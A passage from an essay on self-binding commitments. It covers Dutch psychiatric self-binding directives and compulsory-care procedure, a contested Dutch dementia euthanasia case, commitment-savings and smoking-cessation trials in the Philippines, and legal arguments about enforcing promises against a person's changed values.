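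Half of the 65 opponents had logistical worries, such as a directive going out of date without anyone noticing. Twenty-six thought their judgement when ill could still be valid, and the same number objected that overriding it would be disrespectful or would violate their rights. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and did far more damage when depressed. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment in both states. If they were well when they wrote this, their well self agreed with their manic self, and disagreed with psychiatrists, about what mania is worth.

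The survey had a low response rate, under 6 per cent with carers included, and the wording of its question was also a weakness. The question began by telling people that some think self-binding is a good idea. It then asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode, without mentioning compulsory treatment. A patient whose plan was to stay out of hospital could therefore have answered yes. At least one opponent took the question to cover such plans, and worried about someone who had asked to stay at home and then became dangerous.

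Most respondents assumed that a directive should apply only once a person has lost the capacity to make decisions about treatment. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with other models, including one in which a patient's long-term values take priority over those she holds when ill. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to use such directives against a change of values. The middle-aged Russian can understand his options, weigh them and explain his choice, so he would pass a clinician's test of capacity.

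The UN's Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to end involuntary treatment, and it doesn't accept the idea that some people have an impaired capacity to make decisions. Gergel and colleagues think their results count against that position, since many patients describe losing this capacity and want others to step in when that happens. The majority's view can't settle what the minority is entitled to, but a directive binds only the person who signs it, so its opponents lose little as long as nobody pressures them to sign. Only a few respondents raised the danger of such pressure, including one with a very controlling family.

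### How the Dutch system works

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and has used a new version since January 2020. Few other countries have such a law. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) describes interviews in Germany, the Netherlands and England, of which only the Netherlands uses these directives.

A patient writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care, and she must be competent to decide these matters when she does so. According to a factsheet from the Dutch care provider Fivoor (2020), she can bring relatives or a patients' advocate. She sets out as precisely as she can which kinds of compulsory care she accepts, in what circumstances and for how long. She and the clinician attach a care plan. The medical director of the institution also signs the directive and sends a copy to the public prosecutor.

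None of this allows anyone to treat her against her will. When the circumstances she described arise, her clinicians still need a judge's authorisation. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the ordinary procedure for compulsory care:

1. The public prosecutor begins preparing a petition and appoints a medical director.
2. The medical director appoints an independent psychiatrist, who sees the patient and reports on her symptoms and the risk they create.
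3. A care manager proposes a treatment plan, and the medical director checks that it meets the legal requirements.
4. The prosecutor petitions a civil judge, who decides.

In an emergency the mayor can authorise temporary compulsory care instead.

Under the Dutch government's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the law on compulsory mental health care, the judge in the ordinary procedure must find that a mental disorder creates a risk of serious harm, that no voluntary or milder treatment would be enough, and that the proposed care is proportionate and likely to work. The law defines serious harm fairly broadly, including severe financial damage, serious neglect, and annoying behaviour that provokes others to aggression.

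A self-binding directive is useful mainly because it can allow others to intervene earlier. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed a psychiatrist whose patient had listed signs that would appear well before he met the legal standard of serious harm. Another patient said she never becomes dangerous enough to be admitted under the usual rules, though she still needs help.

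This is about as careful as a conditional safeguard gets, because the patient chooses the trigger, people outside her family judge whether it has occurred, and she can change or withdraw the directive in the meantime. The drawback is delay. Nauta and Meynen report that critics have called the law a "bureaucratic monster", and one nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. The authorisation should have taken three days at most, but it took longer.

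Several people have proposed ways to speed this up. Van Melle and colleagues propose letting the patient's trusted person and her psychiatrist apply jointly to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting*, an explanatory memorandum to a draft reform bill, describes a shortened court procedure for directives. The bill would also let clinicians give temporary compulsory care based on a directive before the judge has ruled. That would help a patient who goes from well to psychotic in two days, but for a short time the people treating her would judge whether the trigger had occurred.

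### Directives in practice

In 2020 and 2021, Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. They believed theirs was the first study of people with experience of directives that the law enforces. Participants were largely positive, as one would expect of people who had chosen to write or work with directives, so their accounts of the failures are more informative.

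Several of these failures concerned the trigger. One patient had written that a little excitement was acceptable, and she found it hard to say where ordinary high spirits ended and mania began. Another patient's sister, who had watched earlier episodes begin and knew what to look for, rang the clinic to warn that things were going wrong. The staff had seen the patient the day before and thought she was fine, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

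Other directives failed because nobody read them in time. One woman had asked in her directive to be medicated as soon as she was admitted, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it for a week. A man had asked his doctors to replace antipsychotics with a drug used to treat their side effects. They kept giving him something else, and after twenty years he had given up on psychiatrists. A clinician who helps write a directive can at least warn the patient which requests nobody will honour.

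Directives also get better with use. One woman said she learned something from every episode, including which drugs suited her, and added it to her directive. An agent guarding against a single lasting change of values can't improve its safeguards this way, because it gets only one attempt.

A directive may even reduce the need for force. The policy expert said that just having a directive calmed some patients enough to continue treatment voluntarily. A psychologist described a patient whose hospital stay could double if medication started late. These are professionals' impressions of particular patients, and nobody compared those patients with similar ones who had no directive.

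Good evidence on outcomes is still missing. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed 50 articles for the reasons people give for and against directives, but did not measure results. King's College London's summary, *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, calls for pilot projects with safeguards such as capacity assessment and independent review.

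The closest thing to an outcome study of self-binding is a 2022 French trial by Tinland and colleagues, in which former patients helped people with severe mental illness write ordinary advance directives with no self-binding clause. Over the following year, 27 per cent of the people they helped had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 per cent of the control group. So planning ahead can reduce compulsion, but the trial didn't test what a self-binding clause would add.

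Dutch patients rarely write self-binding directives, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one. Professionals attributed this to the work involved and to patients' lack of insight into their illness. One patient was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years before anyone mentioned it. Low take-up is therefore weak evidence of how many patients would want a directive if someone offered to help them write it.

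### A written request for euthanasia

Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* explains that dementia falls under a separate act, not the Dutch law on compulsory care. But under the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002, a person can leave a written request for euthanasia that a doctor may act on once the person can no longer express her wishes. Among other things, the doctor must be satisfied that the patient made the request freely and after careful thought, and that she is now suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

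In 2012 a Dutch woman learned that she had Alzheimer's disease. She wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent, and that she did not want to go into a home for people with dementia. In early 2015 she revised this to ask for euthanasia at her own request, when she herself thought the time was right.

In March 2016, at 74, she moved into a nursing home. She was often distressed there and often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said things weren't bad enough yet. The home's doctor concluded that she could no longer make the decision and was suffering unbearably. Two independent doctors agreed that the legal conditions were met.

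In April the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. While the doctor was giving the final drugs, the woman tried to get up, and her relatives held her until the doctor had finished.

The directive could be read in two ways. The woman might have been asking for euthanasia if she ever had to live in a dementia home, which she had always ruled out and where she now was. Or she might have been reserving the decision for herself, in which case she never made it. The 2015 version described the circumstances she dreaded well enough, but it left her later self to judge when the time had come, and her illness took away that ability first.

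The committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that the doctor hadn't acted with due care. It thought that the directive was too unclear to rely on and that she should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary tribunal reprimanded the doctor in 2018, and a higher tribunal reduced this to a warning the following year. Prosecutors also charged her, arguing that she should have tried to find out whether the woman still wanted to die. In September 2019 a court in The Hague cleared the doctor, ruling that the woman was too ill to give a meaningful answer.

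On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the criminal court's decision and set aside the disciplinary one. The higher tribunal had required a directive that left no room for doubt. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may interpret an unclear request in light of everything else she knows, including what the patient told other people. The request must still cover the case in which the patient can no longer express her wishes, and the doctor must watch for anything in the patient's words or behaviour that suggests her present condition isn't the one she had in mind.

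The court was reasonable to allow interpretation, since few people write a directive that fits what later happens. But the ruling also gave the doctor a great deal of power. She reads the directive, decides what counts as a sign against it and carries it out, though an independent doctor has to examine the case first. When a patient says "not yet", the doctor has to decide whether this expresses a wish or only distress, and no one can correct her afterwards.

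It isn't clear that this woman's values had changed. Her repeated statements that she wanted to die fit what she had written, and so does a wish to wait a little longer. She may have lost the ability to combine the two into a decision. The philosophical dispute over dementia mostly concerns patients who are content with a life they once dreaded. The Supreme Court didn't have to resolve that dispute, because Dutch law lets a doctor act on a directive only if the patient is suffering unbearably at the time.

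### Putting up money against temptation

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010) reports a trial that the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some smokers a savings account. A smoker who opened one deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back. If he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

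Only 11 per cent of the smokers who heard the offer signed up. After six months, the smokers who had heard it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it must have raised the chance of quitting among those who signed up by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

A urine test detects only the last few days' smoking, so someone could have stopped for a week to get their deposit back. The researchers therefore ran a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody still had money at stake. The difference was still there, which suggests that a temporary penalty can create a lasting habit.

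However, about two thirds of the people who signed up lost their money. Out of every hundred smokers who heard the offer, roughly eleven accepted, seven of them lost their deposit, and three people quit who otherwise wouldn't have. That is probably worthwhile for public health, but the seven were still smoking and had also lost money, though they had agreed to those terms.

The economist Anett John studied such failures in *When Commitment Fails* (2020), a trial with low-income savers, also in the Philippines. Her contract required regular deposits, and each client chose the penalty for falling behind. About 27 per cent of the people offered the contract accepted it. The offer raised average bank savings considerably, but 55 per cent of those who accepted broke their contracts and paid the penalty.

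John's best explanation is that these clients set their penalties too low. They knew they would be tempted but underestimated how much, so they chose penalties that cost them something but didn't change what they did. People who understood their weakness better, by her measures, were less likely to sign up and less likely to default if they did.

This is a problem for anyone who bases a safeguard on a guess about how a later self will feel about it. Gandhi's fence had the same flaw, since a larger bribe made it worth giving up his possessions. Savers can draw on plenty of past experience with temptation, whereas a person facing her first major change of values has little comparable experience.

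Both trials had clear triggers and impartial judges. A laboratory test or a missed payment leaves little to argue about, and the smokers' bank already held the money, so it didn't need to sue anyone. Most buyers still broke their contracts, so a precise trigger does not make up for a stake that is too small.

The trials can't show why each person defaulted, because the data would look the same whether a saver who stopped paying in had given way to temptation or had decided that the money would do more good in her sister's shop. In the second case, the penalty punished her for acting on her new view.

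### Should the law hold people to their promises?

In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, the legal scholar Bagchi argues that defenders of contracts have paid too little attention to people like this saver. Defenders usually argue that promising makes people freer because it gives them the power to bind themselves. Bagchi agrees that this power is valuable. But people keep thinking after they promise, and because their knowledge is limited, they ought to keep revising their commitments. A binding promise lets their older values prevail over their newer ones.

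Bagchi is responding to the philosopher Dori Kimel, who argued that promises mostly don't threaten autonomy. Kimel associated changing one's mind with spontaneity, and thought autonomy has more to do with the lasting and important parts of a life. Bagchi doubts that people revise only trivial decisions. People give up careers, marriages and religions, often after years of thought. Such a change can look like a whim to others, who see only the moment when the person acts.

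Kimel also points out that a cautious person can promise less, for instance by promising only to try. Bagchi replies that this protects people who already have doubts. Someone who feels certain won't add an escape clause, though she may need one most. The clause she would need, "unless I change my mind", would also make the promise worth very little to the person receiving it.

Kimel's remaining defence was that a decent person will release someone from a promise that has turned out badly. This works when the trouble is visible, such as an illness or a lost job. It works less well when only what the promisor cares about has changed, because the other person may not see that as a good reason to release them, as the Russian's wife did not.

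In Bagchi's view, people can decide for themselves how much to promise, since some prize constancy and others prize growth. But contract law applies to everyone. She argues that if the state enforced promises simply because people had made them, it would favour moral stability over moral growth, which a liberal state should not do. It therefore needs some other reason to enforce contracts. She accepts that people may not impose losses on others merely because they have changed their minds.

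That argument is stronger against self-binding than against ordinary contracts. A builder who has bought bricks loses money if his customer backs out, so a court can protect him without taking sides between the customer's old values and her new ones. When a woman binds only herself, nobody else has relied on her vow, so a court that enforced it would be doing so entirely for the sake of her earlier self.

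Refusing to enforce such commitments isn't neutral either. It always lets the later self overrule the earlier one, even when the later self has been drawn into a cult. People who value constancy might fairly complain that the law helps them keep their promises to a bank but not to themselves.

The Dutch law on psychiatric directives largely avoids this difficulty. It is meant to override a patient's refusal when illness has taken away her capacity to judge her own interests, so she can still change her mind while she is competent.

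### What later approval can establish

Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients treated involuntarily later thought the treatment was justified. Schelling's worry about Ahab applies here, because by then the treatment is over and the patients are enjoying its benefits. Psychiatrists could address much of this worry by also asking patients who were left untreated.

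Suppose 200 people with bipolar disorder had signed directives, and clinicians followed a randomly chosen half of them. Most of the untreated patients would also recover in time, and could then say whether they wished somebody had stepped in. Both groups would be judging from much the same outlook, the one they had when they signed, so a large difference between their answers would be informative, though such a trial might well be unethical.

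The same trial would not help evaluate safeguards against a lasting change of values. Most people who got their old values back would be glad, and so would most people left with their new ones, whether the changes had been traps or improvements.

Waiting longer wouldn't help, because the people left alone won't recover their old outlook as the patients do. Asking for reasons would help when someone's new values rest on a false belief or on threats, because an investigator could discover either. It wouldn't help with the landowner who still knows everything he knew at 25 but now cares more about his family's comfort than about the peasants. To judge whether a safeguard should have changed him back, the investigator would have to decide how much the peasants matter.
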